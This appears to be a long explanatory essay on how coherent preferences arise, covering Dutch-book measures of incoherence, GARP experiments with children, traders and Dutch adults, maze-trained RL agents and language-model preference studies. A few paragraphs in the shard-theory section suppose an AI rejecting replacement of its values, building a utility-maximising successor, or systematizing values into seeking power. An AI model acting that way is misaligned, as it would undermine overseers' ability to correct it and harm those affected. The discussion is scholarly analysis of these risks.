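A measure of incoherence can also stay the same when the reasoner improves. Suppose the reasoner makes the same mistake about two unrelated digits, then corrects its prices for one of them. Before the correction, a trader could bet on both digits and gain 40 cents on $2.40 at risk, which is a sixth. Afterward, the trader can bet only on the remaining mistake and gain 20 cents on $1.20, which is still a sixth. If we instead divide the gain by the most that the reasoner could lose on any single share, the rate falls from two thirds to one third. *Measuring the overall incoherence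 of credence functions* compares several measures and argues that one based on Dutch books, and a matching one based on the distance to the nearest coherent beliefs, best capture how incoherent someone is overall.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, propose using rates of incoherence to guide uncertainty about logic and mathematics. They are responding to Savage's question of how to represent uncertainty so that a person can learn just by thinking. A rate can describe a reasoner's beliefs on a single day, which the logical induction criterion doesn't do. But calculating the rate requires knowing which statements can be true together, and the reasoner may not have worked that out yet.

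### Which changes help

Some corrections don't reduce the sure loss. Suppose the reasoner prices "even", "not even" and "divisible by two" at 0.6 each. It notices that the first two conflict and lowers "even" to 0.4, so those two prices now add up to 1. But a trader can still sell "not even" and "divisible by two" for $1.20 and pay out only $1. The trader can also now make a sure 20 cents by buying "even" for 40 cents and selling "divisible by two" for 60 cents. If the reasoner had lowered "not even" to 0.4 instead, all three prices would have been consistent.

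Other changes reduce the sure loss but may make the beliefs less accurate. One way to measure inaccuracy is to take the difference between each price and the truth, counted as 1 or 0, square it and add up the results:

| Prices for "even" and "not even" | Sure loss | Inaccuracy if even | Inaccuracy if not even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
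| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.45 |

Moving to 0.55 and 0.55 halves the sure loss and improves accuracy whether the digit is even or odd. Moving to 0.9 and 0.2 also halves the sure loss, but makes the reasoner much less accurate if the digit is odd.

*Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, by Konek, explains that the philosopher Julia Staffel has proved that anyone with incoherent beliefs can move them towards coherence in some way that is guaranteed both to make them more accurate and to reduce how much a Dutch book can extract. Konek thinks Staffel's strategy for showing why it is good to be less incoherent needs a small change. Even if the strategy succeeds as it stands, it shows only that some path towards coherence helps at every step, and a reasoner still has to find that path.

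Ordinary learning doesn't always follow it. *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2022) points out that Bayesian updating, or conditioning, can make an incoherent agent less coherent. Suppose the mountaineer thinks a storm 40% likely and no storm 70% likely. Her barometer falls in 80% of cases with a storm and 20% of cases without, and she thinks it 44% likely to fall. To update, she multiplies each belief by the chance of what she observes and divides by how likely she thought that observation was:

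| | Before | Barometer falls | Barometer stays steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| No storm | 0.70 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Total | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.14 |

If the barometer falls, the total moves closer to 1, and a trader can take less of her money. If the barometer stays steady, she becomes certain that there will be no storm and is less coherent than before, although she followed the same rule in both cases.

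## Children and traders: how consistency of choice changes with age and experience

Grace's impression is that people grow more coherent with time. Economists have measured how consistent people's choices are at different ages, and the results partly support her. But the tests check only whether some utility function fits a series of choices, so someone can pass and still make the Allais choices.

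### A test that needs only prices and purchases

Suppose a shopper has €10 to spend on apples and pears in each of two weeks:

| | Apple | Pear | She buys | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | €1 | €2 | 5 pears | €5 |
| Second week | €2 | €1 | 5 apples | €5 |

In the first week she could have bought five apples and two pears for €9. She took five pears instead, so she likes them at least as much as five apples and two pears. If she always likes more of each fruit, she must prefer five pears to five apples. By the same reasoning, her second purchase implies she prefers five apples to five pears. No utility function that increases with the amount of each fruit fits both purchases.

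The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out such contradictions, including ones that span many purchases. If her choices show, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that she likes basket X at least as much as basket Y, then GARP requires X to cost at least as much as Y whenever she buys Y. The economist Sidney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, some utility function fits all of them.

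Afriat also devised an index of how serious the violations are. We shrink the shopper's budget on paper and count a basket as rejected only if she could have bought it with the smaller sum. With €9, she could still have bought the other basket each week, so the contradiction remains. It disappears only when the budget falls to €5, half of what she spent, so her index is 0.5. If she had bought two apples and four pears in the first week, and four apples and two pears in the second, the other basket would have cost €8 each time, and her index would be 0.8. An index of 1 means she has no violations, or only ones that a tiny cut in the budget would remove.

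A test with only two purchases is easy to pass. The shopper fails only if she spends less than a third of her money on the cheaper fruit in both weeks. If she could buy fractions of a fruit and divided her money at random each week, she would fail one time in nine. Experimenters therefore ask people to make more choices and compare the results with what random choice would produce.

A failure doesn't show which kind of incoherence caused it, and the shopper may have come to like pears less during the week. To reduce the chance that tastes change, experimenters usually collect all the choices in one sitting, then pick one at random and give the person what she chose.

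### Ages seven, eleven and twenty-one

Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, in *GARP for Kids* (2001), gave the test to 31 second graders, 42 sixth graders and 55 economics undergraduates in Oregon, aged about 7, 11 and 21. Each participant got 11 sheets, each listing three to seven combinations of bags of potato chips and boxes of juice, and circled the best combination on each sheet. Because the combinations were listed, the children didn't have to work out what they could afford. Participants had 30 seconds per sheet and then went through all the sheets again. Finally, they could change their choice on the one sheet that counted, and they took home what they had chosen on it.

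| | Average violations | Participants with none | Average Afriat index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 7 | 4.3 | 26% | 0.93 |
| Age 11 | 2.1 | 62% | 0.96 |
| Age 21 | 2.0 | 65% | 0.94 |
| Random choice | 8.3 | 2% | 0.75 |

A choice counts as a violation if it conflicts with any other, so the maximum is 11. The simulated random choosers pick each combination as often as the real participants did.

The number of violations halves between the ages of 7 and 11 and changes little after that. The index changes much less because the youngest children's violations were frequent but small. Seven-year-olds are therefore far less coherent than undergraduates if we count violations, but not if we measure how large the violations are.

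In their working paper, Berry, Harbaugh and Krause (2001) argue that the ability to choose rationally is not innate but develops quickly. The claim that it is not innate goes beyond their evidence. Their youngest participants were already in school and chose much more consistently than if they had chosen at random, so the experiment can't show whether children start out incoherent. It also compared different children at each age instead of following the same children as they grew.

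The levelling off after age 11 could be a result of the test itself. Undergraduates may care less about free snacks, and a harder test might separate them from the sixth graders. Harbaugh and colleagues cite an experiment on sharing money, where 9% of 142 students violated GARP, and another with ten budgets and eight kinds of goods, where 57% of 42 students did.

Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues (2019) asked children aged 5 to 11 to choose between pairs of toys, pairs of lotteries, and pairs of ways to share with another person (*The development of consistent decision-making across economic domains*). Consistency developed differently in the three areas, which would be surprising if children were learning a single general skill of avoiding contradictions.

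### Dutch adults

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013) reports a longer test, run online with 1,182 Dutch adults. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided a budget between two accounts in which points had different prices. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid out one of its two accounts, with each account equally likely.

The average index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove a person's contradictions. People with low incomes scored 3.3 percentage points lower than people with high incomes, and people with less education scored 2.6 points lower than people with more. The largest gap was by age, with older people scoring 5.1 points lower than younger people. These scores aren't comparable with those of the seven-year-olds in Oregon, who seem more consistent, because 25 choices along a continuous line give a person many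 more ways to contradict herself than choices from 11 short lists.

A high score doesn't guarantee sensible choices. Someone who always puts everything into the first account never contradicts herself, because she could be maximising the points in that account. But both accounts are equally likely to pay, so when points in the first cost more, she could have had the same chance of a larger prize by putting everything into the second. To detect this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of every choice, with the accounts and prices swapped. The shopper who spends everything on the more expensive fruit in both weeks makes such a pair of choices. With the mirror images included, the average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

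In the published version, Choi and colleagues also report that, among households with similar income, education and occupation, a one-standard-deviation increase in consistency goes with 15–19% more household wealth. They used the score of whoever managed the household's money. Adding income from earlier years hardly changed the result. They interpret this as a sign that the test captures a general ability to make decisions. That is plausible, but a careful person might both save more and pay closer attention to an online experiment, without either causing the other.

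### Children who were given cards to trade

List and Millimet (2004), in *The Market*, tried to separate the effect of experience from the effect of who seeks it. They gave the snack test to 277 young people, most of them between 6 and 16, at a shopping mall hosting a sports-card show. Those who had come to trade cards averaged fewer than two violations, compared with about 4.5 for those who were just visiting the mall. Each extra year of age was associated with about 0.5 fewer violations.

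Consistent children may simply be more likely to take up trading. So List and Millimet gave some of the other visitors about $25 worth of cards and memorabilia, depending on the hour at which they took the test. Seven months later they invited everyone back for a similar test with gum and candy bars. Only 104 returned, including 73 who had not been card traders at the start:

| | People | Average change in violations |
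|---|---|---|
| Got cards and became regular traders | 19 | −3.58 |
| Got cards and traded only those | 21 | −0.43 |
| Got cards and never traded | 2 | about +5 |
| Got no cards and stayed out of the market | 23 | +0.09 |
| Got no cards but started trading anyway | 8 | about −4 |

List and Millimet compare the 40 people who traded the cards they were given with the 23 who got no cards and didn't trade. The first group improved by about two violations more, a difference that chance alone would produce about 8% of the time. But this comparison leaves out ten people, including eight who started trading on their own and improved a great deal. With everyone included, violations fell by an average of about 1.6 among those who got cards and about 1.0 among those who didn't, a difference of only about 0.6. When List and Millimet use the gift to estimate the effect of trading, they can't distinguish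 the effect from zero. In the published version, which has data from more than 800 subjects, they again find evidence that markets make choices more consistent.

The children traded cards but chose among snacks in the test, so the effect, if it is real, carries over from one kind of choice to another. Trading may have taught them not only what cards are worth but also how to compare options more carefully.

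List and Millimet also set up bargaining markets in which every buyer was a child who had violated GARP. After a few rounds, prices still settled where economic theory predicts, so an observer who looked only at prices could not tell that the buyers' preferences were incoherent. However, the sellers took a larger share of the gains than they did from experienced, consistent children.

### Owners who won't swap

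Trading experience is more clearly connected to the endowment effect, a tendency to value something more because one owns it. Suppose an experimenter hands out mugs and chocolate bars at random, half of each, and lets people swap. If 70% prefer mugs, then 30% of the mug owners and 70% of the chocolate owners should want to swap, which is half of all participants. The total is the same whatever share of people prefer mugs, as long as nobody is indifferent. In real experiments, fewer than half swap.

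Someone who keeps whatever she has is hard to exploit, but she passes up swaps she would have liked. The economist John List reported in 2003 that the most experienced dealers in the sports-card market didn't show this tendency. Among ordinary collectors, only those who made at least six trades a month were free of it.

Growing older doesn't seem to have the same result. Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund (2001), in *Are adults better behaved than children?*, found that even large increases in age don't reduce the endowment effect. So the endowment effect may persist even as a child's GARP violations fall by half with age.

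The dealers may not have changed their preferences. *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"* distinguishes uncertainty about which good a person wants from uncertainty about trading itself, and conjectures that the second matters more. If so, dealers swap freely because trading no longer worries them. Experience also does not remove every anomaly. In another study, List found that professional card dealers sometimes valued a larger set of cards less than a smaller one.

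### Why choices become more consistent

Correction by losses is the explanation closest to the money-pump arguments, but it fits the snack experiment badly. Children who chose inconsistently still went home with chips and juice, and nobody told them they had made a mistake, though losses elsewhere might have taught them. In the card experiment, improvement was greatest among children who became regular traders after getting cards and children who started trading without a gift. But these children chose to take up trading, so they may differ from the rest. The Dutch results don't suggest steady learning from losses either, since older people were the least consistent despite having had the most time to learn. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because the old and the young also differ in schooling and health.

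Better arithmetic doesn't explain much in the snack experiment. Among the 37 sixth graders whose mathematics scores were available, those with higher scores had slightly fewer violations, but the relationship could easily be due to chance, and a sample this small could reveal only a strong one. Attention probably matters more. The seven-year-olds changed two choices on average when they looked again, and those who changed more ended up with fewer violations than their first answers would suggest. Changing choices didn't help the older participants.

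Memory may limit consistency later in life. In another experiment, Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues found that older adults were about as consistent as younger adults when choices involved two goods, but less consistent when they involved three. People with better working memory were more consistent. If memory is the cause, a person who has become coherent can become less so as their memory declines.

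Children may also be finding out what they like. In the experiment with toys, sharing and lotteries, Brocas and colleagues found that consistency was related to how well children knew their own preferences. Reasoning ability and control of attention didn't fully account for the improvement. A child who hasn't decided how many bags of chips a box of juice is worth has a gap in her preferences, which she may fill as she gets older. Another child may have coherent preferences but answer too quickly. The test can't distinguish either child from one whose preferences really are cyclic, because it records only one final choice per sheet.

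Finally, people can learn a rule that lets them pass the test. The older adults in the memory experiment relied on simple rules more than the younger ones did, which helped them stay consistent when there were only two goods. Harbaugh and colleagues had planned to compare the children with economics faculty and graduate students, who knew the theory behind the test. Most of these economists chose combinations at the ends of the lists, and explained afterwards that they knew this would keep them from violating GARP. They cared more about avoiding embarrassment than about getting the snacks they wanted. The economists who didn't do this had some violations.

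## Reinforcement learners in mazes: where a trained agent's preferences come from

The Oregon experiment couldn't show how the children's preferences began, because even the youngest had already been making choices for years. Researchers have more control over an artificial neural network, a program that turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers called weights. They can start it from random weights, choose everything it learns from, and then test its preferences. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, did this with agents that learned to find coloured shapes in mazes.

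### Why the learner starts without a utility function

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and an algorithm adjusts the agent's weights according to a numerical reward. Brown and Young's agent takes a picture of an 8 × 8 maze as input and outputs a probability for each of four moves. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object, which ends the episode, and −0.1 for every other move. If it reaches the goal on its eighth move, its total reward is 1 − 7 × 0.1 = 0.3. If it never reaches the goal, the episode ends after 200 moves and its total reward is −20.

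At first all 4.8 million weights are random, so the agent's moves are unrelated to the goal, but it sometimes reaches the goal by chance. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then changes the weights slightly so that moves that led to more reward than expected become more likely in similar pictures. Each stage of training lasts 3 million moves, and every episode takes place in a new maze.

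The reward function gives every episode a number, so it ranks episodes coherently. But it is part of the training program, and the agent doesn't consult it when choosing a move. PPO also trains the network to estimate future reward, but uses this estimate only to adjust the weights.

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that agents of this kind usually won't come to value reward itself. Suppose someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as "if there is trash in view, grab it". Even if the robot later discovers that the button causes the reward, Turner thinks it has no reason to press the button, because training has strengthened its tendency to deal with trash rather than to seek reward.

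In response to the objection that training selects for agents that collect a lot of reward, Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the maze, an agent that wants to reach red objects does as well as one that wants reward.

In 2023 Turner added that his essay concerns methods like PPO, which adjust an agent's tendencies directly without using a model of the world to plan. Other methods, such as value iteration, calculate with reward more explicitly. Value iteration keeps a table of how good each situation is and works backwards from large rewards, however distant, until the agent's choices lead to them. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, mentions the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Even PPO might produce a network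 that has learned to plan for reward, if such planning worked well in training. So Turner's argument shows that an agent need not adopt reward as its goal, but doesn't rule out that it could.

de Font Reaulx describes two conflicting demands on any account of reward in natural agents: it should be a simple signal that updates the learner, and also something the agent tries to achieve. Turner keeps the first and drops the second. In the mazes, though, reward could not have settled the agent's preferences even if the agent had wanted nothing else. A reward for reaching red crosses gives no reason to prefer a blue ring to a black diamond.

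### Many narrow values or a few general ones

Turner's essay is part of *Shard Theory* (2022), a series by Pope, Turner and colleagues about how learning produces values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked, explains that in this theory human values are "shards", influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. For example, when you see a friend smile, your brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet your friend or tell a joke, which makes you more likely to have such thoughts in similar situations. *Shard Theory: An Overview* extends the idea to artificial learners and describes the aim as explaining how an agent's history of reinforcement shapes its values.

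Some people sympathetic to shard theory conclude that intelligent systems are unlikely ever to be strongly coherent, meaning that they choose every action to maximise one fixed utility function. Evolution selected animals for leaving descendants, but they ended up with separate drives such as fear, play and affection, each of which had helped their ancestors in certain situations. Training a network also strengthens whatever worked before, so we might expect it to produce a similar mixture. An agent with such a mixture would use its present values to judge any proposal to replace them, and might reject it, just as most people would refuse a pill that turned them into expected-utility maximisers.

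Opponents reply that a system can complete a long, complicated task only if it keeps thousands of actions aimed at the same result, so people who want such tasks done will train systems to do this. An agent might also leave its own values unchanged and build a successor that maximises a utility function. These are good reasons to expect coherent behaviour within a task, but they don't show that all of an agent's values will fit together, since someone can run a company single-mindedly for ten years and still be torn about everything else.

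Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) proposes a way for narrow values to become coherent. An agent may come to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and more general one, as when someone with many separate moral intuitions becomes a utilitarian and cares mainly about total welfare. Ngo thinks that simplicity, which favours the general value, competes in this process with conservatism, which favours keeping the values the agent already has. Both pressures plausibly arise in neural networks, since training tends to favour simple solutions but changes the weights only gradually.

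Becoming more coherent could make an agent's behaviour worse. An AI that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiles of resources might replace all three with the goal of gaining power over the world. Ngo thinks discussions of shards tend to overlook this. Someone who values honesty for its own sake may start lying whenever it seems useful if she becomes a utilitarian.

A commenter on Ngo's essay asked why an agent that values three things would stop valuing them just because it found a simple idea that covers all three. Someone who wants a particular gear to turn once a minute will still want that after learning what the whole machine does. Ngo replied that narrow values often leave it unclear what to do, and that a capable mind would notice such problems and try to fix them. For example, a person with rules against lying and against hurting people may have no way to decide when the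 rules conflict, and may not know what counts as a lie.

Ngo's reply works best for preferential gaps, which an agent can fill without contradicting itself. But the reply doesn't show that the agent will fill them with a single general value, since the agent could instead add an exception for each conflict. Ngo also describes how further training can make values narrower. An AI that has learned to acquire resources may end up valuing only money if money is the only resource in its later training. He accepts that value systematization is very speculative, and notes that people hardly ever feel an urge to systematize their taste in food.

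### Twelve goals and 276 pairs

Brown and Young used three colours (red, blue and black) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring), which make 12 objects. They first trained 12 agents, each with a different object as its goal. Then they made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy a second time, with one of the eight red or black objects as its goal. They left out blue because the network receives red and blue in equivalent ways, so the results would have mirrored those for red. In total they had 12 + 96 = 108 agents.

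In the test, each maze contained two objects. Brown and Young added the color green and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, for a total of 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent faced every pair in 100 episodes, for a total of nearly three million episodes across all 108 agents. Brown and Young recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

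These agents trained in mazes that held only one object at a time, so training never rewarded them for choosing one object over another. An agent that would choose the cross over the ring, the ring over the plus, and the plus over the cross could still have earned full reward in training.

### A score for every object

To test for coherence, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. If objects A and B have scores *s*(A) and *s*(B), the model predicts that the agent will choose A over B with probability

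1 / (1 + *e*^(*s*(B) − *s*(A))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability rises towards 1 as A's lead grows. Elo ratings in chess work the same way.

The model allows random choices but requires their frequencies to be consistent with one another. Suppose an agent chooses the cross over the ring three times as often as the reverse, and the ring over the plus twice as often as the reverse. Under the model, it must then choose the cross over the plus six times as often as the reverse, or in 86% of cases. If it did so in only 60% of cases, its preferences would still be transitive, but no set of scores would produce those frequencies. If it usually chose the plus over the cross, its preferences would form a cycle.

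This standard differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Someone who maximises expected utility always takes the option she prefers, whereas these agents may sometimes take the other one. The test also includes no gambles, so it can't show whether the agents satisfy independence or continuity.

Brown and Young divided the 276 pairs into four groups of 69. They fitted the scores to three groups, predicted which object the agent would choose more often in each pair of the fourth, and repeated this until they had predicted every group. They left out pairs where the two frequencies differed by less than ten percentage points. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time. If an agent's preference in each pair were an independent coin toss, the predictions would be right about half the time.

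The figure is an average over nearly 300 agents. Besides the original 108, it includes agents whose training mazes also held a second object that brought no reward. Those agents had some reason to favour their goal over that object, but training still left their preferences undetermined for almost all of the 276 pairs.

Some of the wrong predictions are probably due to chance. If an agent is equally drawn to two objects and reaches one or the other in every episode, 100 episodes will show a gap of at least ten points about 37% of the time, and no model could predict which object will come out ahead. But even with nine in ten predictions right, the preferences could include some cycles. The 24 objects form 2,024 trios, and Brown and Young don't report how many of these are cycles.

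The frequencies may also not show some of what the agents do. Suppose an agent reaches the ring in six episodes, the plus in two, and neither in 92. The comparison between ring and plus ignores the 92 and records a 75% preference for the ring based on only eight episodes. An agent that always went to the nearest object would seem indifferent between all of them, because the objects appear in random places. The scores are averages, so they can't rule out the dependence on context that shard theory predicts.

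### What earlier training leaves behind

Shape generally affected the agents' preferences more than colour did, though this depended on the shape. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black had the least influence, perhaps because the walls of the maze were also black.

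Agents often kept their preferences from the first stage after the second. An agent that learned to find blue diamonds and then red crosses still favoured blue objects and diamonds far more than an agent that had only learned to find red crosses did. Most agents ignored most objects, but those whose goals had covered more colours and shapes pursued a wider range.

When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for it. An agent that learned red diamonds and then red crosses came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent that started with red crosses. Order often had this effect on crosses when the goals shared a feature, but Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

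Two agents trained on the same pair of goals can thus end up with different preferences, because the second stage of training changes a network that the first stage has already shaped.

### Predicting preferences from a training history

Brown and Young explain these results with a method they call latent policy gradients. Instead of simulating millions of weights, it simulates ten variables, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. The value of an object depends on these variables. If two objects have values *v*(A) and *v*(B), the predicted chance of reaching A is

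*e*^*v*(A) / (*e*^*v*(A) + *e*^*v*(B) + 1),

where the 1 represents reaching neither.

The method simulates each stage of training by changing the variables step by step in whatever direction most increases

*p* + *τh*(*p*).

Here *p* is the chance of reaching the goal, and *h*(*p*) is its entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is largest when *p* is a half and zero when *p* is 0 or 1. The number *τ* sets the weight on this entropy. Without the entropy term, the best *p* would be 1 and the goal's value would keep rising, but the term stops the rise at 1/*τ*. Brown and Young's data gave a *τ* of about 0.7, which corresponds to a value of about 1.4 and an 81% chance of reaching the goal.

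A simplified version shows how this explains the effect of order. Suppose all features start at 0 and change equally fast, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training continues until the goal is worth 1.4:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Red cross | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
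| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

After the first stage in the second row, a red cross is already worth 0.70 because it is red. The second stage adds another 0.70, split equally between red and cross. This raises red to 1.05 and gives the cross 0.35, half of what it would have got without the earlier training. The diamond keeps its value of 0.70 because nothing in the second stage lowers it. The agent now values a red diamond at 1.75 and a red cross at 1.40, so it prefers its old goal to its new one. With a blue diamond and a red cross, each feature would end up at 0.70, whichever goal was trained first.

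The full method lets some features change faster than others and training on one feature raise or lower the value of another. With the fitted numbers, about two thirds of the gain in value goes to the shape when an agent trains on a red cross, and a little over half goes to the colour when it trains on a red diamond. These splits match the preferences of the two agents described above.

The method has 57 adjustable numbers, which are the same for all 298 agents. Brown and Young measured how far its predictions were from the observed frequencies, with zero for a perfect match:

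| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Give every outcome the same chance | 0.368 |
| Use only the last stage of training | 0.204 |
| Use both stages but ignore their order | 0.153 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 |
| Fit a separate score to every object for each agent | 0.092 |

Ignoring the first stage makes the predictions much worse, but ignoring the order of the stages barely affects them. So although order does affect preferences, either it accounts for little of the variation in them or the method doesn't capture its effect well. The last row uses each agent's own choices in the test, so it isn't a prediction. With the same fit to all the agents, latent policy gradients correctly identified the favoured object in 88% of clear cases when Brown and Young counted episodes that reached neither object, and in 79% when they left those episodes out.

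The method also works for training histories it wasn't fitted to. When Brown and Young held out a quarter of the histories at a time, the error was 0.153, almost the same as before. They also fitted the method only to agents with one stage of training and used it to predict the preferences of agents with two. The error rose to 0.185, about half the 0.378 from giving every outcome the same chance.

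All the agents used the same kind of network and training algorithm, and were trained in one or two stages in similar mazes. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so they couldn't check how much its preferences depended on its random starting weights. They attribute shape's greater influence to the kind of network they used, and warn that values may not be simple sums of features in more complicated settings.

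### Consistency without a penalty

These agents don't seem to have become consistent by losing reward. No one offered them the series of trades that money-pump arguments describe, and inconsistent preferences between the objects would not have reduced the reward most of them got in training. They also didn't need to be consistent to learn, since an agent can find red crosses without consistently ranking the other objects.

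A simpler explanation is that the agents apply what they have learned about features to new objects. If an agent's attraction to a red cross is the sum of its attractions to red and to crosses, then the red cross has the same value whatever else is in the maze. The other 23 objects would also have fixed values, and preferences based on those values can't form a cycle.

Brown and Young's results support this explanation. When they fitted a value to each of the ten features for each agent, instead of to each of the 24 objects, the error was 0.125. Fitting the features achieved 88% of the improvement that scoring every object separately makes over treating all outcomes as equally likely. An agent's preferences among the 24 objects can therefore mostly be described by adding up the values of ten features.

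If this is right, an agent can be consistent in one area but not in others. Adding up colours and shapes prevents cycles among coloured shapes, but it wouldn't make an agent weigh money today against money next year in the same way each month. A researcher could probably also override the effect by rewarding cyclic choices among crosses, rings and pluses, just as a trainer could reward cyclic pizza swaps. If the agent learned to make those choices, that would show its earlier consistency was a habit of generalisation that reward can undo.

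The experiment doesn't show preferences becoming more coherent over time. Brown and Young tested agents only at the end of a stage. The agents with two stages began as copies of the agents with one, so the tests cover the same line of training at two points, both after at least 3 million moves. But Brown and Young report a single accuracy figure for all the agents, so we can't tell whether the second stage made preferences more or less consistent. They tracked reward throughout training, and it often dropped when the goal changed and then quickly recovered. But reward only measures how well an agent finds its current goal, so we can't use it to tell how the agent chooses between other objects.

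The agents may not have begun with incoherent preferences. An untrained agent that moves at random would reach each of two objects about equally often. Its choices would then fit the score model perfectly, with the same score for every object, and would show no conflict between preferences. Whether to call such an agent indifferent or say it has no preferences yet is partly a matter of definition.

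To see how consistency develops, researchers could save copies of a network at many points during training and test each copy on all 276 pairs. If the agent starts out inconsistent and losses remove the inconsistency, the early copies should have clear cycles that become rarer as training continues. If consistency comes from how networks generalise, cycles should be rare at every stage, and preferences should be consistent as soon as they are strong enough to measure.

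## Language models: how consistent their stated preferences are

The maze agents showed their preferences by where they went. A language model, a neural network that has learned to continue text, can also state its preferences when asked. So researchers can ask it about far more than coloured shapes, but consistent answers may be weak evidence of what the model will do.

### Five hundred outcomes in pairs

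Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, questioned 23 language models about 500 outcomes, including getting a kayak, an asteroid devastating the Earth, and some AIs becoming citizens of Japan. In each question, they described two outcomes, A and B, and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the two outcomes, because a model may favour whichever comes first.

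Since a model can choose differently on different occasions, they gave each outcome *x* a mean utility *μ*(x) and a spread *σ*(x). It is as if the model drew a new utility for each outcome from a bell curve every time, and picked the outcome with the higher one. The predicted chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ( (*μ*(x) − *μ*(y)) / √(*σ*(x)² + *σ*(y)²) ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. Suppose a kayak has a mean of 1.0 and a spread of 0.6, and a horse has a mean of 0.4 and a spread of 0.8. The means differ by 0.6, and the square root of 0.36 + 0.64 is 1, so the model should choose the kayak with probability Φ(0.6), or about 73%. The maze agents' scores work similarly but have no spreads.

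The formula predicted answers better for more capable models, including answers that had not been used to fit it. Mazeika and colleagues also drew trios of outcomes at random and checked for cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of trios were cycles, compared with the 25% expected if every preference were a coin toss. The utilities of OpenAI's GPT-4o stayed much the same when they translated the questions, reworded them or added typos.

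These results show much more structure than chance would produce, but they are compatible with many cycles. The 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million trios, so a rate just under 1% would mean roughly 200,000 cycles. Many of the trios are also easy to rank, such as a kayak, a fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike, so a model can order them without finely tuned preferences.

### Gambles and delays

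A ranking of outcomes doesn't show that a model treats risk as expected utility theory requires, so Mazeika and colleagues also offered lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They estimated each lottery's utility from the model's choices and compared it with the average utility of the prizes. If $100 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of −1, the lottery should have a utility of 0. The estimates depend on how often the model picks one option over another, so the method doesn't force a lottery's utility to equal the average.

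Other lotteries left the odds unstated. For example, "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" is a lottery over the possible candidates, and the model has to supply the probabilities itself, as Savage's mountaineer does. Whether or not the odds were stated, the gap between a lottery's utility and the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes was smaller in more capable models. This is evidence that their answers come closer to the expected-utility formula, but a small average error could still hide the Allais pattern, in which each choice may depend on a tiny difference in expected utility.

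In a related test, the models compared stages on the way to good and bad results, such as working hard and getting a promotion. More capable models valued a stage more closely according to the results it was likely to bring. This pattern disappeared when Mazeika and colleagues stated unrealistic odds, for instance that hard work makes promotion less likely. They conclude that the models value some outcomes as means to an end. But an expected-utility maximiser that believed the stated odds would have adjusted how it valued the stages, so the models may have relied on what usually happens in the world, or not believed the odds.

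An experiment on delay by Mazeika and colleagues suggests another kind of incoherence. GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and various sums up to five years later, and its choices fitted a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens. Suppose money *t* months away is worth 1/(1 + 0.1*t*) of its value today. Then $1,500 in a year is worth about $682 now, so the model chooses $1,000 today. If we delay both payments by two years, the $1,000 is worth about $294 and the $1,500 about $326, so the model chooses the $1,500. Two years later, if it still discounts from the day someone asks, it will choose the $1,000. The researchers always offered the smaller sum immediately, so they didn't observe such a reversal. But the curve implies one, and counting cycles among outcomes would not reveal it.

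### Making one option better

In *Incoherent Values?* (2026), Ajayi, Chowdhury and the philosopher Seth Lazar tested whether a model's preferences extend to new cases. They took statements from the *Utility Engineering* list and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best, with the original in the middle. The versions in each set, which they call a ladder, differ in one property, such as the quality of a generator or the depth of a recession. 100 ladders remained after a second language model checked the order of the versions.

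Each model compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. For one ladder and one comparison statement, this produces seven win rates, one for each version. If the model prefers better generators, a better generator should never win less often than a worse one against the same statement. A model's score is the share of its 3,000 sets of win rates in which the rate never falls from one version to the next better one. A model that chose the fourth version in 50% of trials and the fifth in 45% would fail on that set, even if its win rate rose at every other step.

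Most models could take the test either with or without reasoning, which here means writing out intermediate steps before answering:

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
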